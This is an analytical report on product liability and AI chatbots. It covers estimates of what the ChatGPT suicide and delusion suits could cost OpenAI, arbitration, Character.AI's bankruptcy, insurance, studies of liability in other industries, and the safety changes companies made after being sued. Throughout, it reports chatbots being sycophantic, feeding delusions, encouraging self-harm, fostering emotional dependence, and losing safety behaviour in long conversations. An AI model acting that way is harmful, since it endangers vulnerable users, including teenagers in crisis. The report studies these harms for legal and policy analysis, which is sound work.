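A rough estimate of what the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases, and any that join them, could cost OpenAI requires assumptions about how many suits there will eventually be, how often OpenAI pays, how much it pays, and what it spends on lawyers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suits | 33 | 100 | 800 |
| Share in which OpenAI pays | 25% | 50% | 50% |
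| Average payment | $2m | $6m | $20m |
| Legal costs per suit | $0.5m | $1m | $2m |
| Total | $33m | $400m | $9.6bn |

The low case assumes that no more families sue and that the rule on suicide defeats most existing suits. The middle case uses the K.G.M. award as the average payment. The high case starts from Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week, or 78,000 a year, kill themselves after probably discussing suicide with ChatGPT. If 1% of their families sued, there would be about 800 suits. The high case's average payment of $20m would require large punitive damages. None of the totals includes penalties owed to the states.

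The high total is nearly 300 times the low one, so nobody should rely on a single figure. The range can still help show which safety measures could save a developer more in claims than they cost. Suppose that a developer faced one of these totals every year and had annual revenue of $67bn, Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Suppose also that making its model less sycophantic would halve the claims but reduce revenue by 1%, or about $670m, because users would like the model less.

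In the middle case, the change would save the developer $200m in claims. But it would lose about $335m in profit, even if half the lost revenue would have been spent on computing to serve those users. The change would clearly pay for itself only in the high case, where it would save $4.8bn.

A safety measure that users don't notice is much easier to justify. If better classifiers or more testing halved the claims, the developer could justify spending up to $200m a year on them in the middle case, but only about $16m in the low case. Moderate liability therefore gives a large developer a reason to hire more safety staff, but not to give up even a small part of its users' engagement. The calculation leaves out bad publicity, which could easily cost more than the damages.

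### Claims that go to arbitration

These estimates assume that the plaintiffs can get to court. OpenAI's terms for American users bar class actions and send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Arbitration is usually confidential and its decisions set no precedent, so a win for one family does little to help other families with similar claims.

A Texas mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms that her son had accepted at 15, which also capped its liability at $100. Developers can't always enforce such terms against a child, because minors can usually cancel their contracts. The terms also don't normally bind people who never accepted them. For example, Suzanne Adams's estate claims that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions, and that claim doesn't depend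 on any agreement between her and OpenAI. In California, relatives who sue for their own loss after a death can often avoid an arbitration clause that the dead person accepted. The people most likely to face arbitration are adults who used a chatbot and survived, such as those who say that ChatGPT made them delusional.

Arbitration probably matters more for small losses than for deaths. Suppose a model's bad financial advice costs 100,000 users $300 each. The total harm is $30m, but few people will start an arbitration over $300, and they can't combine their claims in a class action, so the developer may pay almost nothing. Some law firms respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, which can be expensive for the developer because it often has to pay a fee for each.

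State attorneys general don't have this problem, since a state hasn't agreed to the terms that users accept. They can seek penalties when many people each suffer a small harm, the kind of harm private suits are worst at addressing.

### Character.AI and the judgment-proof problem

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled *Garcia* and several other families' suits. They have not disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much the families received or how much of that Google paid. These amounts matter for deterrence because Google, unlike Character.AI, could afford almost any settlement.

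On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise or sell its business under court supervision. It owed more than $50m, and Disney had made an opening bid of $20m for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360 emphasises the cost of developing the product. The company might have failed without a single lawsuit, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence that tort law can shut down a developer.

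In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32m, subject to court approval. Anyone with an unpaid claim will probably have to collect from that money, because a bankruptcy filing pauses lawsuits against the company and the court can let a buyer take the business free of old claims. The money goes first to bankruptcy costs and lenders with collateral. People with injury claims normally share what remains with other unsecured creditors, although they may also be able to collect from the company's insurance.

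Suppose the sale brings in $32m, the bankruptcy costs $4m, and injured users have valid claims of $50m on top of $50m in other debts. If no lender has collateral, $28m is left to cover $100m, and each claimant receives 28 cents on the dollar. If lenders have collateral for $20m of the debt, only $8m is left for the other $80m, and each remaining claimant receives 10 cents. In the earlier example, the $5m of safety work would still be worthwhile at a payment rate of 28%, but not at 10%.

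A company that can pay at most $28m has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. The prospect of losing the business may frighten its owners, but they can take money out before the claims arrive. Google paid $2.7bn in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, the Wall Street Journal reported, and much of that went to Character.AI's shareholders. The deal came six months after Sewell Setzer died and two months before his mother sued.

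When a small developer can't pay a judgment, it matters more whom else the plaintiff can sue. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and several of the ChatGPT suits name Microsoft. If courts hold such companies liable, they have a reason to ask how safe a small developer's product is before supplying a model or money. Otherwise, a large company could leave its riskiest products to startups with few assets to lose.

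Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has $131bn on hand, more than thirteen times the high estimate for all the claims in the ChatGPT cases. A frontier developer is more likely to underpay for ordinary injuries because plaintiffs can't prove their cases than because it has run out of money.

### How insurance could put a price on safety

An insurer that covers a developer's liability has a financial reason to care how safe the developer's models are. In the earlier example, $5m of safety work reduced the expected harm from $40m to $15m. If the developer were liable for all of that harm, an insurer would have to charge about $40m without the safety work and $15m with it, plus its own costs. The developer would therefore save $25m in premiums by spending $5m, and would get that saving immediately instead of years later when a case reached trial.

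But insurance premiums depend on how much courts make developers pay. If the developer expected to pay for just 10% of the harm, its premiums would fall to match, and the developer would skip the safety work with or without insurance.

The insurer must also be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charges both the same premium, an insured developer has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers usually limit it by setting deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of each loss, and by requiring inspections as a condition of cover. An insurer could require a developer to run the same long test conversations on every new model, and raise the premium if a model was more sycophantic than the one before it.

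Insurers have had trouble assessing the risk of hacking and data breaches. EconoFact notes that they lacked reliable data on past losses, and that judging a company's risk can require intrusive access to its internal systems. Both problems apply to chatbots. A developer may replace its model several times a year, which makes last year's claims a poor guide to this year's. It also may not want an outsider to examine its training methods.

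### Insurers' exclusions in 2026

Many insurers are declining to cover the risk instead of pricing it. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover most businesses buy (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By August, there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and businesses had no state-approved product to replace the lost cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

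AI exclusions in insurance policies can reach well beyond chatbots. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that companies use AI to draft marketing and screen job applicants, and that courts often read the phrase "arising out of" very broadly in insurance contracts. An insurer could refuse to cover an ordinary discrimination claim because software had ranked the applicants. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

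These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that train it. They might improve safety a little, because a business without coverage bears the loss when its chatbot injures a customer, and so has more reason to choose a safer model or demand that the developer share the loss. But a small business may go bankrupt, leaving the victim with one fewer company to collect from.

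### When developers insure themselves

Companies that train AI models have trouble getting enough insurance. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of insurance for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. That would cover most of the middle estimate of what the ChatGPT cases could cost, but only about 3% of the high estimate.

Part of the reason is that a single model serves hundreds of millions of people, so a bad update can reach all of them at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the few who have an accident in any year. Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another insurance broker, as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

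OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It has also considered creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the developer. Premiums paid to a captive stay within the same group, so the developer still bears the whole loss unless the captive buys cover from an outside insurer.

Paying claims without outside insurance doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence, because the developer has no moral hazard and keeps everything it saves by preventing an injury. But it has no insurer with money at stake that could demand tests and refuse to cover a dangerous release. Victims also depend on the developer still having the money when their cases end.

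Even a well-insured developer would have to pay some damages itself. California doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so OpenAI would have to pay any that a court awarded.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors that a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. It added that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

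Anthropic also disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission and said that its insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, it has promised some customers uncapped indemnities, which cover certain legal losses without an upper limit. Such promises move losses from the business that uses a model to the company that trained it, which can do the most to make the model safer. In AI contracts, though, these indemnities usually cover copyright claims and not injuries.

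*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing's list of risks includes liability for what AI agents do. These warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic fears product liability. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list anything that might go wrong.

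The prospectus has more detail on what safety precautions could cost. Anthropic told investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more safety testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If a developer with $183m in daily revenue delayed a release by a month and lost 1% of that month's revenue as a result, the delay would cost about $55m, or about nine times the K.G.M. verdict.

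## What product liability did to safety in other industries

Makers of cars, aircraft, vaccines and medical devices have faced strict product liability for decades, and economists have studied whether it made their products safer. Most older studies found no fall in accidents that they could link to liability. The most encouraging evidence comes from medical devices, which seem to have become safer after lawsuits. But liability has also driven useful products off the market, and with small aircraft this may have caused accidents.

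### The case that liability adds little

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability deserves credit only for the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already demand. Companies can lose so many sales over safety that they have a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, even though the cars may not have had a mechanical fault.

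Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied, to find out how much liability adds to safety. George Priest found no effect on national accident rates, but many of the accidents he counted may not have involved a product. Robert Martin, a lawyer who had represented the aircraft maker Beech, found that the rate of fatal accidents in small planes fell steeply from 1950 to 1969, before makers faced strict liability. It fell less steeply over the next twenty years, even though the industry's liability costs rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986.

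John Graham compared deaths in American cars from 1950 to 1988 with the number of reported court cases over how well cars protected people in a crash, and couldn't detect any benefit from the lawsuits. He also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. Liability contributed to or sped up some of the improvements, but Graham didn't think it was necessary for any.

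Richard Manning studied the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits against its makers rose from about two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, but liability raised its price twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability often isn't worth its legal costs for widely sold products. They find it easier to justify for products that get little attention from the press and regulators, and for injuries to strangers, who aren't customers the maker could lose. ChatGPT is very widely sold, so their argument against liability seems to apply to it. But they accept that customers respond weakly to injuries that are rare or hard to trace to a product, and deaths linked to chatbots are both rare and hard to trace.

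### The reply

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that none of these studies examined what would happen without any liability. Injured people could already sue a careless car maker before strict liability, so the studies measured only the effect of a stricter rule. Negligence suits might have prevented thousands of accidents, and the studies would not have detected it.

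Polinsky and Shavell answered in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010) that if negligence suits had made companies take precautions, a stricter rule should have made them take more, and accidents should have fallen. That doesn't follow if the stricter rule required little more than the old one, as may have happened in design cases. But the number and cost of lawsuits also rose enormously in those years. If a ninefold rise in liability costs didn't make aircraft noticeably safer, that is evidence against liability having a large effect on safety, whatever the legal rule.

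A smaller effect could easily have escaped notice. Suppose that 25,000 people die in cars each year, that design defects cause 2% of those deaths, and that liability prevents half of the deaths from defects. Liability would then save 250 lives a year, but a change in drunk driving could hide the resulting 1% fall in total deaths.

Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives of large companies. They found that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did, but often gave companies no clear idea of what to change. Polinsky and Shavell leave out surveys of executives because they don't measure accidents. They also point out, fairly, that their critics can't name a study showing that product liability reduced accident rates.

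The finding about unclear signals seems especially relevant to chatbots. A developer that loses a case over sycophancy learns that jurors thought its model was too agreeable, but not how much less agreeable the next model must be to avoid liability.

Lawsuits may also improve safety indirectly by giving the press and regulators information they wouldn't otherwise have. Graham wanted to ban confidential settlements for that reason. *Garcia* ended in a largely confidential settlement, so other developers and parents learned less from it than they could have.

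### Small aircraft after 1994

In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this age limit as a natural experiment. It compared the accident risk of planes still subject to product liability with that of planes no longer subject to it, using a sample of 20,000 planes from federal records for 1982 to 2003. A plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18, so a change in risk at that age probably comes from the people who own and fly it.

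When the maker's liability for a plane ended, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary of the published paper. Owners flew these planes less often, including at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. This is another example of moral hazard, since owners took less care while the maker was liable.

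The experiment can't show whether liability improved aircraft design, because it held design constant. Its findings are also hard to apply to chatbot users, since a suicidal teenager is unlikely to take less care because his parents could sue. Moral hazard is more plausible for a business that rents a model, because it may test the model less thoroughly if the developer has promised to cover the business's losses.

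Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability had made flying more dangerous in another way. Rising liability costs reduced sales of new small planes by 90%, so pilots kept flying old ones. They estimated that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability may not explain the whole fall in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession. But Cessna, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, started again after the 1994 law cut the number of lawsuits.

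A model that runs on a user's own computer is roughly equivalent to a homebuilt plane. If lawsuits make the main chatbots expensive or overcautious, some users will download a model instead, and no developer will be able to monitor their conversations or withdraw a dangerous version.

### Medical devices

Other researchers have asked whether liability encourages companies to develop new products. In a 1993 study of large American companies in the 1980s, Viscusi and Moore found that those with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. Galasso and Luo cite this in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) as evidence against the common belief that liability discourages innovation. But the finding is only a correlation, and a drug company, for example, may spend heavily on both for unrelated reasons.

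Galasso and Luo found similar effects in earlier work. When some states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, medical device patenting there fell compared with other states. After the press reported accidents with CT scanners, which use radiation to image the body, the whole industry innovated more, especially in features that reduce radiation risk. News coverage prompted that response, so it's unclear how much lawsuits contributed.

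Their 2024 study, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026, examines lawsuits directly, using 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A large group of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, a sued company was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new product of the same type. Other makers of that type of device also slowed down, though by less. New products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the companies' patenting never fell.

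Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by the safety content of patents. This is the best evidence that lawsuits improve products. But the lawsuits may not explain all of the improvement, because plaintiffs tend to sue over unusually dangerous devices, and the next device would probably have been safer anyway.

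Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, which may explain the slowdown. If companies follow that advice, California's rule on later fixes may delay more improvements than the *Ault* majority expected.

Liability did the most damage in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with jaw implants, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers then began refusing to sell to makers of all kinds of implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. In their draft, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. They estimated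 the cost of the lost devices at $4.1bn a year or more.

The suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later.

### When liability works, and how AI compares

Lawsuits seem to improve safety when customers and regulators have missed a danger and the maker can afford to fix it. Medical devices fit this description because the FDA can't discover every problem before a device goes on sale. Lawsuits had no visible effect on the safety of small planes, which the government already regulated closely and whose buyers had their own lives at stake. Lawsuits also drove useful products off the market when a company, like the implant suppliers, stood to lose far more from a market than it could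 earn there.

| Condition | Other industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | A few large companies supplied implant materials, earned little from them and left | A few developers supply the most capable models, and for some of them models are the main business |
| How well buyers see the risk | Aircraft buyers study safety records | Users can't easily compare how models behave in long conversations |
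| Existing regulation | Federal agencies set detailed aircraft standards and review many medical devices before sale | No federal agency has to approve a chatbot |
| Speed of design changes | Planes stay in use for decades | A developer can replace a model for all its users in a day |
| Tracing injuries | Federal investigators examine every civil aircraft accident | Transcripts show what the model wrote, but not whether the user would have been harmed anyway |

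Liability has more room to improve safety for chatbots than it had for planes, because chatbots are weakly regulated and their buyers are poorly informed. Users can learn from press coverage that people have died, but not whether a rival's model would have responded better. The sceptical argument is weakest for victims who weren't the user, like Suzanne Adams.

Fast design changes help only if the developer acts before a verdict. If the ChatGPT cases last as long as the device cases did, jurors will judge a model that OpenAI replaced years earlier. By then, OpenAI may have fixed the fault or introduced a different one.

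Because so few developers supply frontier models, the greatest danger is to the small companies that rent them. A frontier developer is unlikely to abandon chatbots over lawsuits, but it could refuse to supply mental health startups that bring in little revenue and carry a lot of risk. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. Some people would then lose an app designed for their problems and turn to a general chatbot instead.

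Information about injuries affects who gets sued. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA collected reports on 100 categories of medical device in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that the likelihood of lawsuits depended substantially on whether such reports were public. Conversations with chatbots are usually private, so a family may never learn that a chatbot was connected to a relative's death unless they get into the relative's account.

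### Where the comparison fails

The implant case is a poor argument for protecting AI developers from lawsuits over other companies' apps. DuPont supplied a raw material and didn't design the implants, whereas the company that trains a model is often the one best able to fix it. An exemption like the one from 1998 could remove that company's incentive to fix the model.

Chatbots may also prevent some of the harm that plaintiffs accuse them of causing, since a user who would never call a hotline might accept comfort from a model. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a legal bias against new kinds of risk can discourage products that are safer overall. In a 1999 experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Nobody knows whether chatbots reduce suicides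 overall, so we can't tell whether such a bias would lead to more deaths here.

It will also be hard to measure whether the ChatGPT cases or the social media verdicts reduced harm. Nearly 50,000 Americans kill themselves each year. If chatbots caused 200 of those deaths and lawsuits prevented 100, the total would fall by 0.2%. Researchers could learn more by running the same test conversations on models released before and after the lawsuits.

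The statistical studies also don't separate changes to a product's basic design from safeguards added around it. For most products this hardly matters, because a guard on a saw protects the user as well as a safer blade would. The difference matters more for chatbots. Even if lawsuits reduced chatbot injuries as much as they seem to have reduced injuries from medical devices, no one could tell from the injury figures alone whether the models themselves had become safer.

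## What AI companies changed after they were sued

A company's announcements usually make clear whether it retrained its model or only added safeguards around it. OpenAI's, which are the most detailed, describe several rounds of retraining as well as parental controls, alerts and age checks. Some of that work, however, began before any family sued the company over a death.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* on 4 August 2025, three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In a passage quoted by The American Bazaar, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also began reminding users in long chats to take breaks. The same month, it made GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic, the default model.

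On 26 August, the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The post doesn't name the family, but OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans earlier than it intended. It also admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in a long conversation, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it was trained to refuse.

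A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Its tests had shown that such models follow safety rules more consistently. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), published on 29 September, OpenAI said that parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off ChatGPT's memory or set hours when it can't be used. If software detects signs of self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case and may alert the parents.

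The table lists OpenAI's main changes and the suits in chronological order. It lists warnings and access limits separately from other safeguards around the model because those two are usually the cheapest to add.

| Date | Lawsuit or change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Break reminders | Warning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model | Model behaviour |
| 26 August 2025 | *Raine* filed | |
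| 2 September 2025 | Plan to send sensitive chats to a reasoning model | Surrounding safeguard |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | Access limit and surrounding safeguard |
| 3 October 2025 | Default model retrained for users in distress | Model behaviour |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits filed | |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | Access limit |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT | Model behaviour |
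| 7 May 2026 | Alerts to a contact chosen by an adult user | Surrounding safeguard |
| 14 May 2026 | Training to notice danger that builds up over time | Model behaviour |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Mostly surrounding safeguards |

Some of these changes are hard to classify. Passing a conversation to another model leaves the first model unchanged, but the user gets a different reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the hours when they are active. If the estimate is that they are under 18, ChatGPT restricts violent role play, depictions of self-harm and some other content.

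The removal of GPT-4o matches the lawsuits most closely, since all eight of the first coordinated cases concerned that model. OpenAI (2026) gave a commercial reason, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered the warmth its fans liked. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying subscribers objected. It then kept the model in ChatGPT for nearly six months after the Raines sued, and let other businesses keep using it after that. If the lawsuits pushed OpenAI to drop GPT-4o, they seem to have influenced the company less than its subscribers did.

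### Character.AI, xAI and Meta

Character.AI made a much more drastic change by banning minors from open-ended conversations with its characters, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It had begun blocking sexual conversations with minors a year earlier, in October 2024, on the day Sewell Setzer's mother sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It phased in the full ban by limiting minors to two hours a day and then reducing that limit until the ban took effect on 25 November 2025. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and that the company would check ages with its own software and outside tools.

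The ban is an access limit, though it probably protected minors better than a modest improvement to the model would have. It did nothing for adults, who could still talk to the same characters. It also depends on age checks, because a 15-year-old who passes for an adult gets the adult product.

xAI's main change came in January 2026, when it restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok over sexualised images, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation. Ashley St. Clair, whose suit pleads a manufacturing defect, sued the same week. xAI then sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. That may discourage other users from suing, but it doesn't make Grok any safer.

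Meta accepted limits on minors in its settlement with the states, as Wilkins (2026) describes in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*. Of the changes companies made after they were sued, these most clearly resulted from legal action, but they apply to social media and don't require Meta to retrain a chatbot.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most detailed figures on the effect of any of these changes. OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. It also tested the retrained GPT-5 and the August version on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations to see how often each responded as OpenAI wanted. Separately, clinicians compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's.

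| Type of conversation | Users showing signs each week | August GPT-5 responded as intended | October GPT-5 responded as intended | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

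The test scores are good evidence that retraining changed the model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how many people it helped. OpenAI itself defined a good response. It also chose conversations that were likely to make its models fail, so a 9% failure rate on the suicide test doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary replies to suicidal users are bad. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated separately that in real use, undesired responses had fallen by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

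OpenAI also promised to test every future model before release for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. That could matter more than any single update, because OpenAI had no test that could have stopped the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described another attempt to make ChatGPT safer in long conversations. OpenAI trained its models to interpret ordinary-looking requests in light of earlier messages. It also had a separate model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT could use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%".

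OpenAI didn't give a starting point, so that figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In October, it had reported that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. A score that high can't rise by half, so the May test must have been harder or measured something else. Neither figure shows how often ChatGPT still fails users after several hours of conversation.

With the May update, OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference in ordinary conversations between replies written with the safety notes and replies written without them. If that holds outside OpenAI's tests, the company wouldn't lose customers by using the notes, so even moderate liability could give it enough reason to use them.

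### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger protections, break reminders and a chatbot that wouldn't encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI automatically applies the teen version to users who are, or seem to be, under 18. It uses different settings, instructions and classifiers, but it isn't a separate model.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, put the same prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to some kind of help.

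| Response to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On the suicide and self-harm prompts alone, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The reviewers still thought much of the advice was clinically sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. But it almost stopped asking questions such as whether the user was safe at that moment.

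The parental alerts did worse. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. Some of these tests lasted as long as an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Four alerts arrived during weeks of other testing, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media had seen mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes. A plaintiff could use that comparison as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

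ChatGPT's human-like persona barely changed. When told that a user's friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. Age prediction also left testers' accounts classified as adult even when the testers claimed to be 13.

These results don't prove that ChatGPT for Teens made the replies worse. OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, and the testers didn't check how consistently they scored the answers. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media helped develop those controls. AI companies also provide some of the money for the institute that ran the tests. These ties make Common Sense Media less likely to be biased against OpenAI, so its harsh rating, "Unacceptable Risk", is more convincing.

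### Harm after the changes

Lawsuits filed in 2026 provide another check on these changes, but some concern earlier deaths. Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over a death in July 2025, before OpenAI had made most of the changes. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after OpenAI had added parental controls and age prediction to ChatGPT, retrained its default model and removed GPT-4o. If his father's allegations are true, those changes were not enough to protect him, though one death can't show whether such deaths had become rarer.

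Kentucky's suit against Character.AI describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't. That suggests the chatbots had improved, although a reporter's short test could easily miss a fault that appears only after weeks of conversation.

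### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

The order of events suggests that lawsuits led AI companies to make safety changes, but dates alone are weak evidence of this. Press reports often imply the connection, and CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) is typical. OpenAI and Character.AI each announced safety measures on the day they were sued, which was too soon to have designed a new safety system in response. Either they were already working on the measures, or they knew that a suit was coming.

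OpenAI has consistently given the first explanation. It wrote in September 2025 that it had begun building family features earlier that year. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A company being sued has an obvious reason to write this, because saying that a lawsuit prompted a fix could look like admitting that the product needed one. But the break reminders and GPT-5 both came before *Raine*, which supports OpenAI's account.

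Other pressures acted at the same time:

- **Regulators.** OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls. Both were then reviewing its plan to restructure the company, so it had a strong reason to satisfy them. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.
- **New laws.** California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind minors to take breaks. It took effect in January 2026.
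- **Sales.** Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. To sell that safely, it needed to know which users were children.

Even the companies may not be able to separate these pressures. Character.AI, for example, attributed its ban to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

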